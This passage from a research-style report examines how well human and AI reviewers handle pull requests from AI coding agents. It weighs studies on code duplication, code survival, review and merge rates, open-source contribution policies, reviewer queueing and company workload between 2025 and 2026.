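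Kraishan's sample is the better one for judging what reviewers have to deal with, because reviewers see submitted changes rather than raw output. But it ends in July 2025, and coding agents have changed a great deal since then.

Instructions may also affect code security. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* describes 360 controlled runs in which researchers varied the agent, the model and the user's request. Small changes to the wording of the request were the most effective way to reduce weaknesses. Similarly, Braz and colleagues had found that human reviewers caught more vulnerabilities when told to concentrate on security.

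### Duplicated code

An agent can write correct code that makes future defects more likely, for example by writing a new function when the project already has one that does the same job. Someone who later fixes a defect in the original may not know that the copy needs fixing too.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for such copies in 617 PRs to a project called crewAI. They used a language model to compare every new function with every function already in the project, and gave each PR the score of its closest match:

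PR's score = highest similarity between any new function and any existing function

Agent PRs averaged 0.29 and human PRs 0.15, on a scale where 1 means the model sees the two functions as identical.

This suggests that agents reuse less code, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. Each PR's score is the highest among its new functions, so a PR that adds more functions has more chances of a close match. If each new function has a 10% chance of closely resembling an old one, a PR with five new functions has a 41% chance of at least one match. Functions can also look similar without being redundant, and crewAI is only one project.

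He and colleagues found no significant increase in duplicated lines after projects adopted Cursor. But their tool usually detects only duplicates of at least ten consecutive statements or 100 tokens (words and symbols), so it would miss a function that does the same job with different code.

Huang and colleagues also used a language model to classify the emotions in reviewers' comments on Python projects. Comments on agent PRs were more often neutral, joyful or sad, and less often angry or disgusted, than comments on human PRs. The researchers suspect that AI code looks so plausible that reviewers relax and don't notice the duplication.

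That may be right, but the study doesn't test it. The duplication scores come from crewAI and the emotion data from a much larger set of projects, and nobody checked whether reviewers had missed particular copies. People may instead see no point in getting angry at a machine. The emotion model was also trained on general English, so it may misread technical comments.

Duplicated code is hard for reviewers to catch, whatever their mood, because the review tool shows the new function but not the old one in another file. Reviewers have to remember that the old function exists.

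### How long agent code lasts

If agents' code is worse, people might have to rewrite it sooner. In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) tracked merged code from five agents and from people, in PRs opened between June and August 2025. They sampled 1,560 commits (saved sets of edits) from each group and checked them again after three days, one week and three weeks.

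Nearly half of the human commits still had every added line intact after three days. The share was lower for every agent at every interval, but the gap was small. In a random pair of one human and one agent commit, the human commit was 5 to 14 percentage points more likely than the agent commit to have kept the larger share of its lines. Later edits to the same files, whoever made them, were also somewhat heavier after agent commits, especially those from Claude Code.

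Kraishan found almost the reverse. Claude Code had the lowest median rate of follow-up changes of any group, at 0.5 per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people. But its typical PR was 495 lines long, almost ten times the length of a typical human PR, which was 52 lines. At those rates, a typical PR would have about 2.5 follow-up changes for Claude Code and about 2.8 for people, so nearly all of the apparent advantage comes from the difference in PR length.

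The two studies also covered different projects and periods. Kraishan followed popular projects for 90 days. Most of the agent PRs that Popescu and colleagues collected came from projects with no stars, although they balanced their sample of commits by popularity. They counted rewriting from the first substantial commit in each PR, before any review, so some of it may be authors responding to reviewers.

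Together, the two studies give weak evidence that agents' code is slightly less stable in its first few weeks. Neither shows that people rewrote the code because it was faulty, since people also remove lines when plans change or to tidy the layout.

### The Amazon outages

Reporters have linked AI-assisted changes to production failures, but the link is disputed in the best-known cases. In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week. Fortune (2026) reported that in one of them, customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their account information for six hours. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) cited a briefing note, seen by the Financial Times, that described a trend of incidents in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Financial Times reported that someone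 had later deleted a reference to AI from an internal document.

Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools. It said an engineering team's mistake had caused that incident, and that Amazon's systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have. It also told Fortune that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that, contrary to the headline, junior engineers did not need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

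Amazon obviously benefits if this account is believed, but it knows what happened and its denial is specific. The published evidence doesn't show that AI-written code took the site down, let alone that a reviewer read a faulty change and approved it. "AI-assisted" could cover an engineer who wrote the change alone after asking a chatbot for advice.

Amazon now requires peer review before anyone gets access to production systems at its cloud business. It added this human check after a separate interruption there, which it attributed to misconfigured access controls.

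### Why tidy code is harder to judge

Reviewers rarely read every line with equal care, so they rely on signs of likely trouble. Confusing names, clumsy structure or a missing test can mean that the author didn't understand the problem. A reviewer may also know that the author is new to that part of the program. But AI systems write tidy code with sensible names even when it solves the wrong problem, and the name on the pull request may reveal little about who understands the code.

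Suppose people submit 100 changes, of which 20 look messy and 80 look tidy. Ten of the messy changes and eight of the tidy ones contain a defect. A reviewer with time to read only 20 changes closely can pick the messy ones and reach 10 of the 18 defective changes. Now suppose an agent submits 100 changes with the same 18 defective ones, but all of them look tidy. The reviewer has to choose at random and will reach about four of the defective changes, so more defects escape even though the code is no worse.

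Passing tests and a clear description can be misleading if they are based on the same mistake as the code. If an agent misunderstands a refund rule, it may write the wrong code, a test that expects the wrong result and a clear explanation of both.

Programmers seem aware of this. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and asked each the same questions about human- and AI-written PRs.

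| Answer | Human PRs | AI-written PRs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning through critical cases themselves is enough evidence to approve | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would withhold approval if still uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Unclear ownership is a reason to pause the review | 14.6% | 29.3% |

They also placed less weight on the author's track record for AI-written PRs, and 64.9% said they initially trusted such PRs less.

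These are answers to a questionnaire, and busy reviewers may behave differently. Evidence from real projects is mixed. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that reviewers had 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-written code, which could mean that they were more careful or that the code needed more corrections. In AI developers' public projects, people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor.

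Developers can take extra care with AI-written code only if they know an AI wrote it. In a laboratory study of 28 developers, described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), participants couldn't reliably recognize AI-written code without help. Rahman and colleagues report that telling developers where the code came from led them to do more of some kinds of checking.

### Experiments with known errors

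*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 385 participants reviewed a code change and decided whether to accept a suggested revision to it. The researchers knew whether each revision was correct, and they varied the code's complexity and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect.

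This shows that reviewers didn't judge a suggestion differently because of its label. It doesn't show whether they miss more defects in code that an AI actually wrote, since any peculiarities of AI code don't depend on its label. Accepting or rejecting one suggestion is also much easier than searching a whole pull request for defects that nobody has pointed out. In an older brain-imaging study of 37 students, which Rahman and colleagues summarize, participants accepted changes labelled as machine-written slightly less often, but that study also tested labels.

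The effect of complexity could matter a great deal if agents write more complicated code, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed. In a study by He and colleagues, Cursor made projects more complex, even after accounting for their size. Cotroneo and colleagues found AI code simpler than human code, and Huang and colleagues found little difference. These results don't necessarily contradict one another, because short samples can be simple while the program they belong to becomes more complex.

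None of these experiments compared how many defects people catch in AI-written and human-written PRs. That would require PRs of both kinds for the same tasks, a thorough list of the defects in each, and randomly assigned reviewers. Planting the same defects in both wouldn't be enough, because the concern is that AI systems make mistakes of their own that are harder to see. Careful readers catch half to two thirds of the defects in human-written code, but without such an experiment, a team can't assume that its reviewers will do as well with an agent's code.

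## Agent pull requests in public repositories, 2025 to 2026

Reviewers can catch defects in an agent's code only if they read it. Much of the evidence on how often they do comes from public repositories, which store open-source projects' code and its history online. Researchers who studied these records reached conflicting findings, which range from most agent pull requests getting no review to agent pull requests getting about as much review as human ones.

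### The AIDev dataset

Many of these studies use AIDev, a public collection of agent PRs from GitHub. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes 932,791 PRs that five coding agents had written by 1 August 2025. Researchers usually use a subset of 33,596 PRs from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars, because only these come with comments, reviews and a full event history. Kraishan's study of reverts used the same subset.

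The subset holds less than 4% of the PRs. The rest come from less popular projects, many of which are probably one person's work, since the full dataset has 116,211 projects but only 72,189 developers. A personal project may have nobody else to review a change, so a low review rate there doesn't mean that a team has stopped reviewing.

*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that the researchers identified agent PRs by the agents' own accounts, labels that the tools attach, and traces in the commits. A developer who pastes in code from a chatbot leaves none of these, so the PR looks human. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) checked AIDev's comparison sample of human PRs and removed 1,044 that bots or AI agents had submitted. The human PRs in studies that compare the two groups therefore contain an unknown amount of AI help,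 which could make agent and human work look more alike than they are.

The PRs are also old for this field. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) reports that 94% of those in the popular subset date from the second and third quarters of 2025, and the collection stops a month into the third quarter.

### Merge rates and decision times

By the end of AIDev's records, projects had merged 71.5% of the 33,596 PRs, closed 21.6% without merging and left 6.9% open, according to *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026). The table gives each agent's merge rate and median decision time from *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026). Its last column is calculated from newer counts of closed PRs in 489 popular Python projects, published in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and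 Khomh, 2026).

| Agent | PRs in the subset | Merged | Median time to a decision | Merged in Python projects, to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | about 1 minute | 90% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | 54 minutes | 54% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | 2 hours | 76% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | 9 hours | 38% |
| GitHub Copilot's agent | 4,970 | 43.0% | 13 hours | 69% |

Codex wrote 65% of the PRs, so the overall rate mostly reflects its results. Without Codex, the rate would be 51%. Copilot's agent rises from last place to third in the Python projects, partly because the Python study leaves out PRs that were still open, and Copilot had an unusually large share of those. The two studies also cover different projects, so the two columns don't show that Copilot improved.

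Decision times depend partly on how each tool works. Codex opens a PR through the account of the developer who launched it, and that developer may have already read the code and then merged the PR immediately. Copilot's agent opens a draft from its own account, so the measured time may include time the agent spent still working. A decision time, whether one minute or 13 hours, therefore doesn't show whether anyone read the code.

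Merge rates are also a poor measure of whether the code works. Nachuma and Zibran read 60 PRs, half of them merged. Among the 30 rejected PRs, the main reason was a disagreement about design in 10 cases, unfinished work in 7, and incorrect code or failing checks in only 2. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), based on 717 PRs inspected by hand, also concludes that outcomes alone are a poor guide to an agent's performance, because some rejections come from a project's workflow and some reviewers never record a reason.

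The receiving project matters a great deal. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, took 280 projects that had both agent and human PRs and divided the variation in waiting times (on a logarithmic scale) into differences between projects and differences within them:

Share due to the project = variance between projects / (variance between + variance within)

Agent PRs: 1.09 / (1.09 + 2.53) = 0.30

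Human PRs: 0.62 / (0.62 + 3.00) = 0.17

The project is a better predictor of waiting time for agent PRs than for human PRs. In a project one standard deviation slower than average, a typical agent PR waits about 2.8 times as long as it would in an average project, and a human PR about 2.2 times as long.

### How many agent PRs get a review

Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61.4% of the 33,596 agent pull requests. AI systems alone had reviewed another 23%, and people had commented on 15.9%.

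These figures probably understate how much people reviewed. The researchers counted an approval without comment as no review. They analysed 39,122 comments, exactly AIDev's total for general discussion comments, so they may have left out the verdicts and line-by-line comments that AIDev stores separately. Watanabe and colleagues included all three types and found comments from accounts not marked as bots on 7,408 PRs, or 22%, which is higher than 15.9% but still a small minority.

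In projects that also had human PRs in the sample, 28.9% of agent PRs had no recorded review, compared with 34.5% of human PRs, and people had commented on about 30% of each. The paper's counts imply that 74% of agent PRs in the remaining projects had no recorded review. The 61% therefore comes mainly from projects where AIDev has no human PRs for comparison, so it can't show that people neglect agents' code in particular.

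*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* includes a separate study with newer data. The researchers sampled 3,000 projects that had at least ten stars and both agent and human PRs, and retrieved 2,860 of them, with histories up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent PRs had no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the rate for human PRs, which held steady at about 14%.

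| What the researchers counted | Agent PRs | Human PRs |
|---|---|---|
| Duma: no review by a person or an AI, all popular projects | 61.4% | – |
| Duma: the same, only projects with both kinds of PR | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Duma: no comment by a person, only projects with both kinds | 69.9% | 69.2% |
| *3100 Opinions*: no human review, all merged PRs, February 2026 | about 12% | about 14% |
| *3100 Opinions*: no human review, average of the projects' rates, whole period | 34.5% | 30.5% |
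| *3100 Opinions*: no human review, median project, every month | near 0% | near 0% |

Much of the disagreement seems to come from how the two studies define a review. Even for human PRs, Duma and colleagues found that 69% had no human review, while the other study found 14%. Duma and colleagues required a comment. The other team probably also counted approvals without comments, since it reports that 37.9% of human PRs had no review comments.

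The share of agent PRs that go unreviewed also depends on whether the average is taken over PRs or projects. Suppose one project merges 910 agent PRs without reading any, while nine others merge ten each and review them all. Of the 1,000 PRs, 91% had no review, but the average unreviewed rate across projects is 10%, and the median project reviewed everything. Real projects are similarly divided. In Russo's data, differences between projects accounted for 78% of the variation in whether an agent PR drew any review or comment, even after adjusting for the PR, the agent and the project's size and popularity. If some projects discuss nearly every agent PR and others almost none, the overall rate depends heavily on how much weight the busiest projects get.

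Counting PRs, or better still lines, is the best way to estimate how much unread code is entering public software, but counting projects gives a better picture of how they normally behave.

The fall to 12% is encouraging, but projects entered the monthly figures only when they received their first agent PR, so some of the fall could come from later adopters that had reviewed agents' work from the start. The share of projects that merged every agent PR without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. That fits a change of habits, but it could also reflect the later adopters. The same paper cites a study in which individual reviewers approved more agent PRs and commented less over time. Both trends could be real, with people reviewing a larger share of agent PRs but less closely.

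Projects that sometimes skipped review merged 69% of agents' test changes without human review, compared with 25% of agents' bug fixes. An unread test can repeat the mistake in the agent's code, so skipping review can be risky even though tests don't run in the finished product.

### Reading time

Projects merge many agent PRs too quickly for anyone to have read them carefully after they were opened. Russo found that projects merged 57.7% of the successful agent PRs in AIDev's popular subset within six minutes. At 200 lines an hour, the speed limit that Kemerer and Paulk's data support, a reviewer can read 20 lines in six minutes. The median Codex PR changes 63 lines, which would take about 19 minutes.

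Speed alone could reflect how the tools work, so comparing agent and human PRs in the same projects is useful. In those projects, 9.6% of agent PRs and 2.9% of human PRs were merged within two minutes without any recorded review or comment. Merging has slowed since then. In *3100 Opinions*, the median time to merge rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to between two and three hours in early 2026 for agent PRs, and from about five hours to eight for human PRs.

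### Reviews by the person who started the agent

*3100 Opinions* counts comments from the person who started the agent as part of "human review". It also records who took part in each discussion. These figures are averages of the projects' rates.

| People who took part | Agent PRs | Human PRs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
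| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent is considered the author, the person who started it counts as an independent reviewer, and 66% of agent pull requests had an independent review, compared with 48% of human ones. If the agent is considered a tool, that person is reviewing their own work, and the share of agent pull requests with an independent review falls to 25%. The paper treats both readings as defensible. I think the second is closer to the truth for catching defects, because the person who wrote the request may share the mistake that caused the defect.

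Suppose an agent's changes contain 20 defects. Twelve are the agent's mistakes, and eight come from a request that misstated the refund rules. If the person who wrote the request catches half of the agent's mistakes, they find 6 defects. They miss the other eight because that code does what they asked for. A colleague who knows the refund rules and catches half of each kind finds 10. But the requester knows what the change is for, and Microsoft's programmers said that understanding a change was the hardest part of reviewing it. The requester may therefore be better than a colleague at noticing when the agent has ignored the request. These studies counted participants and comments, so they can't show which advantage is greater.

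Some of these comments are instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a formatting failure, rather than reviews. In projects with both agent and human PRs, Duma and colleagues classified 25.9% of people's comments on agent PRs as such instructions, compared with 1.6% of those on human PRs. A person might write one after reading the code carefully, or after only seeing that a check had failed.

People who start agents often have the authority to merge the result. Owners or members of the project launched 43.8% of the agent PRs that Russo examined, but wrote 27.8% of the human ones. Known outsiders launched 3.7% of the agent PRs, although Russo couldn't identify who launched a fifth of them. Chung and Hassan found that people still carried out nearly all merges. However, 76.5% of Codex's PRs went from initial work to a final outcome without a recorded review stage. When a bot performs the merge,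 the log records the bot but not the person who decided to allow the merge.

*Where Accountability Lives* (2026) reports that GitHub doesn't let Copilot's agent approve or merge its own pull request, or let the user who asked for the pull request approve it. These rules force a second person to look at the change only if the project requires an approval before merging. Otherwise, a user with merge rights can merge it alone.

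### Rules for contributors

Most of the PRs in Russo's data came from people already connected to the project. Strangers create a different problem, because they can produce a large change in minutes that a maintainer, who looks after part of a project, then has to evaluate. One reviewer of memory-management code for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, stepped down over this problem, complaining that "the amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much" (Tom's Hardware, *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*).

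Few projects had policies on agents' contributions during the period AIDev covers. Russo found such a policy in only 7 of 316 projects, although more than half had a file of instructions for the agents. Rahman and colleagues note that newer policies generally permit AI help but require contributors to disclose it and a human to take responsibility for the result.

LLVM, a project that develops compilers and related tools, has one of the more detailed policies on AI-assisted contributions. Contributors may use any tool, but they must read everything it produces before asking anyone else to review it. They must also label substantial AI-generated content and be able to answer questions about the work. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* explains that the project adopted the policy after nuisance contributions increased during 2025.

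LLVM's policy rests mainly on the principle that the project should gain more from a contribution than reviewers spend on it. If a change takes a maintainer three hours to understand and helps users very little, the maintainer can call it "extractive" and ask for something smaller or more useful. If the contributor doesn't improve it, moderators can lock the discussion. One of LLVM's examples of an acceptable AI-assisted pull request includes a proof of correctness from a verification tool, which gives reviewers a reason besides tidy appearance to trust the code.

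LLVM also bans agents that post or submit anything without human approval, except for a bot that maintains build files. It doesn't allow AI tools on tasks marked as good for beginners, because those tasks are meant to help newcomers learn.

The Linux kernel's rules grew out of a maintainers' meeting in late 2025. *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026) reports a consensus that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions weren't welcome, and that people should disclose their tools. The current version of *AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, requires the person submitting a patch to review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. An AI agent may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, in which contributors certify that they have the right to submit the code.

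The kernel project also requires contributors to do more of the checking. Before reporting a nontrivial defect, an AI assistant must try to create a reproducer, a small test that triggers the failure. Running a reproducer is usually much quicker than judging from a report whether the defect exists. The assistant must then write a fix, build it, verify that it works, and state plainly what it couldn't test. It may not send anything itself.

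Parts of the Linux kernel have stricter rules. On 3 August 2026 Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains a staging area for drivers that aren't yet good enough for the main kernel, announced that he would reject AI-written patches there, except confirmed fixes to real vulnerabilities. One reason, according to the Russian news report *В drivers/staging ядра Linux перестанут принимать созданные LLM патчи* (2026), is that the staging area, like LLVM's beginner tasks, has simple work that maintainers leave for newcomers to practise on. He also warned that he might treat hidden AI use as an attempt to deceive maintainers. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, opposes a general ban on AI coding tools, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026).

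Disclosure has been harder to maintain. The kernel's original rule asked for an "Assisted-by" tag naming the agent and the model version. In July 2026, Brauner's *coding-assistants* (2026) proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming products gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. The accompanying message mentioned that at least one maintainer was already deleting the tags. By October the maintainers had agreed to drop the requirement. They still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but an account of the discussion quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) suggests putting this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches.

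All of these rules depend on trust, since a maintainer can't verify that the person who signed a patch has read it. They may help mainly by giving maintainers grounds to refuse a change without spending an hour proving that it is bad. Research summarized by Rahman and colleagues found that in projects with such policies, contributors disclose AI use more often and review discussions are more extensive. This could mean better checking, but projects that receive more AI submissions may also be more likely to write a policy.

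Disclosure in the cover letter still tells reviewers about AI-generated code, but the information no longer has to go into the changelog, the permanent description stored with the code. LPAR objects that if serious defects turn up later, it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code introduced them.

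## Reviewer workload inside companies, 2025 to 2026

Reviewers in a company are less free than open-source maintainers to reject or ignore AI-written pull requests, because the requests come from colleagues rather than strangers, and those colleagues' managers have encouraged them to use coding agents.

### How much more code there is

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that significant lines per human-landed diff (a PR that a person merged) rose by 105.9% in one year. Diffs per developer per month rose by 51%, and the paper attributes more than 80% of that increase to AI agents. Meanwhile, the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, though the paper doesn't give the size of the drop, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting. Its authors all work at Meta and were presenting a system that merges low-risk changes automatically,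 so they had a reason to stress the backlog.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines whether writing more code leads to more software. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and used public traces and Microsoft's internal usage data to date each person's first use of an AI tool. It matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

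| Weekly output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

These are averages of each developer's percentage change, so people who had written little count as much as people who had written a lot. Suppose one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110. The average gain is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%. Reviewers handle the total, so their workload may have grown much less than the averages in the table.

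Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, including review. If the amount of code grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by:

[θAˢ + (1 − θ)]^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly the next stage's output responds to a small increase in code, and σ measures how easily code can substitute for human effort. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which makes s equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%, because that stage still needs human effort.

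This fits the idea that review slows software releases, but doesn't establish it. The model assumes that AI output is worth nothing until a person has reviewed it, although projects on GitHub merged many pull requests from AI agents without any recorded review. The researchers also didn't measure how long reviews took. A team that releases once a month can triple the number of changes in each release without releasing more often. The researchers could calculate the effect on releases only for developers who had published one shortly before adopting AI, a much smaller group than the one they used for commits.

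O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* discusses 28 million automated workflows run by CircleCI, which builds and tests software for its customers. Activity increased greatly on the separate branches where developers work, but was flat or falling on the main branch, which holds the shared code. The article also cites Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code at Anthropic, who said that writing code rarely slowed her team down any more and that verification, code review and security had become the bottlenecks.

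*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a November 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Half said that the number of pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools. CodeRabbit sponsored the survey and sells a remedy for that bottleneck, so the 45% figure warrants some caution.

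### How many hours the reading would take

If ten developers each write 1,000 lines a week and share the reviewing equally, with one reviewer for each change, each developer has 1,000 lines to review. This takes five hours a week at 200 lines an hour, the limit that Kemerer and Paulk's data support.

If each developer submits 51% more diffs and each diff has 105.9% more lines, the amount of code grows by a factor of about 3.1:

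2.059 × 1.51 ≈ 3.11

However, Meta's two figures may not cover the same diffs. The growth in length is for diffs that people merged, while the growth in number may include diffs that Meta's systems merged automatically. If none of the additional diffs needed a human reviewer, reviewers would have only twice as much to read.

| Per reviewer, each week | Before | If both increases apply | If only the increase in length applies |
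|---|---|---|---|
| Lines to read | 1,000 | 3,109 | 2,059 |
| Hours at 200 lines an hour | 5 | 15.5 | 10.3 |
| Lines an hour if reading still takes 5 hours | 200 | 622 | 412 |

At IBM's limit of four hours' preparation a day, 15.5 hours of careful reading would have to be spread over four days a week. A reviewer who keeps to five hours a week would have to read over 600 lines an hour, three times the recommended limit, and inspectors who read that fast found far fewer defects per line.

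The calculation may overstate the problem for some teams. Agents often write long tests and repetitive code, which people can read faster than complicated logic. A developer who no longer types most of the code could also, in principle, spend another ten hours a week reading it, but only if the company allows this instead of asking for more PRs.

### Why a small increase can cause long waits

Reviewers don't need to be overloaded for waiting times to rise sharply. PRs arrive unevenly and some take much longer to review than others, so a queue forms even when the reviewer has enough time on average. In the simplest model, one reviewer handles PRs in order of arrival, and both the gaps between PRs and the review times vary at random. If the reviewer is busy for a share u of the time available for reviewing, then:

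mean wait before a review starts = u / (1 − u) × mean review time

| Share of time busy | Mean wait, in review-times |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

If a review takes half an hour on average, the wait is two hours when the reviewer is 80% busy and nine and a half hours at 95%. A 19% increase in PRs is enough to raise the reviewer's load from 80% to 95%. The wait grows so much because a busy reviewer has few free hours to catch up after several long PRs arrive together.

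A team can shorten the wait by sharing one queue. With five reviewers, any of whom can take any PR, the mean wait in the same kind of model is about 0.6 review-times at 80% utilization and 3.5 at 95%. Both waits are much shorter than without sharing, though the wait still grows sixfold between the two levels. Most teams can't share work this freely, because reviewers are more useful in code they already know.

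If the number of PRs doubles, a reviewer who was working at 80% of capacity now has a load of 160%. The queue then grows every week until the company finds more reviewers or lets some PRs through unread, or the reviewer spends less time on each PR. Halving the time per review brings the load back to 80% and cuts the wait to half of what it was before the number of PRs doubled. Reviewers therefore have a strong incentive to skim, and people waiting for approval have little reason to object.

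Real queues are less rigid than the model. Reviewers take urgent or easy PRs first, and authors who face a long wait may find another reviewer or submit less. The model also doesn't show how many more defects a hurried reviewer misses. At Mozilla, a longer queue had only a small effect, but its reviewers weren't reviewing code written by coding agents.

### A company that set out to double its output

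*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed record of what a company does under this pressure. Its lead author also led the study of Cursor in open-source projects. The paper describes a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses and that the researchers agreed not to name. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of doubling productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged PRs per engineer per month. The company paid for the AI tools and put no limit on their use.

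The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 PRs from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 PRs a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. By then about 90% of PRs carried the company's label for AI-written work.

The median PR grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't meeting the target by splitting the same work into smaller PRs. They worked about one more day a month, which accounted for at most a fifth of the increase. He and colleagues also made the same kind of before-and-after comparison as in the Cursor study, but between developers. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%, and the gain grew as people used the tools more. This is well short of a doubling, but reviewers had to handle the whole increase, whatever caused it.

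Across the company, the number of PRs grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so PRs per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of PRs reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%, overtaking human review soon after the target was announced. At most 16% of PRs could have had neither kind of review.

He and colleagues also separated human reviews with a written comment from approvals without one. Commented reviews fell from about 39% of PRs to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at around half. The next table combines these percentages with the growth in PRs to show the approximate change in totals.

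| For every 100 PRs in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| All PRs | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more PRs than before, though on a smaller share of the total. Almost all of the increase came from having more reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three PRs a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The number of PRs with no human review increased about ninefold.

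The table also shows that the number of PRs with a human review rose from 89 to 211, a factor of 2.4, while the number of reviewers rose by a factor of 1.5. Each reviewer therefore handled about 60% more PRs, not twice as many as "twice the load" might suggest. The company handled the rest of the PRs without human review.

The number of commented reviews per person hardly changed while PRs became larger and more numerous, which suggests that reviewers had a fairly fixed amount of time for close reading and approved the rest quickly. The researchers couldn't check this directly because the records don't include reading time. AI reviewers may also have left people with less to comment on.

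At first, waiting times rose as the queue model would predict. The 90th percentile of time from first commit to merge, among merged PRs, climbed to about 66 hours during 2025 and then fell in early 2026. For PRs that got a human review with comments, the same measure rose from about 63 hours to a peak of about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure improved because fewer PRs went through that slower process. Late in the period, the company had also begun using AI review and automatic approval for some PRs.

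AI-written PRs weren't more likely than others to skip human review, once the researchers adjusted for the author, the month and the size of the change. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge, but they didn't go through more rounds of correction. Reviewers may have needed longer to understand them, or the PRs labeled as AI-written may have involved harder work in ways that line counts don't measure.

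### What stable revert rates can mean

Reverts and repairs did not surge after people began reviewing fewer PRs. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of PRs than before. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, revert PRs per developer grew 1.4-fold, while total PRs per developer grew 1.8-fold.

He and colleagues also looked for repairs soon after a merge. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project within seven days of merging their own AI-written PR than after merging another of their PRs. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a PR for a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. The researchers found no significant excess of fixes.

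The most favourable explanation is that the AI reviewers caught about as many defects as the missing human reviews would have. Alternatively, the dropped human reviews may have been catching very little, for instance because people skipped reviewing the simplest changes. Either way, the company would have missed few additional defects by changing who did the reviewing.

The revert rate would probably stay low even if reviewers caught far fewer defects. Suppose 10 of every 100 PRs contain one defect, and one in five escaped defects leads to a revert. If reviewers catch 40% of the defects, 6 escape and the revert rate is 1.2%. If they catch only 20%, 8 escape and the rate is 1.6%. Halving the detection rate adds only 0.4 percentage points, which a shift towards safer changes could easily offset.

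Teams may also have become less inclined to revert faulty changes. If an agent can write a repair in ten minutes, a developer may prefer to fix the fault and keep the rest of the change. He and colleagues found that bug-fix PRs per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than PRs overall. They had no data from the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether developers were clearing old defects or repairing new ones. AI tools also write more uniform PR titles, which made fixes easier to identify, but this explained only part of the increase.

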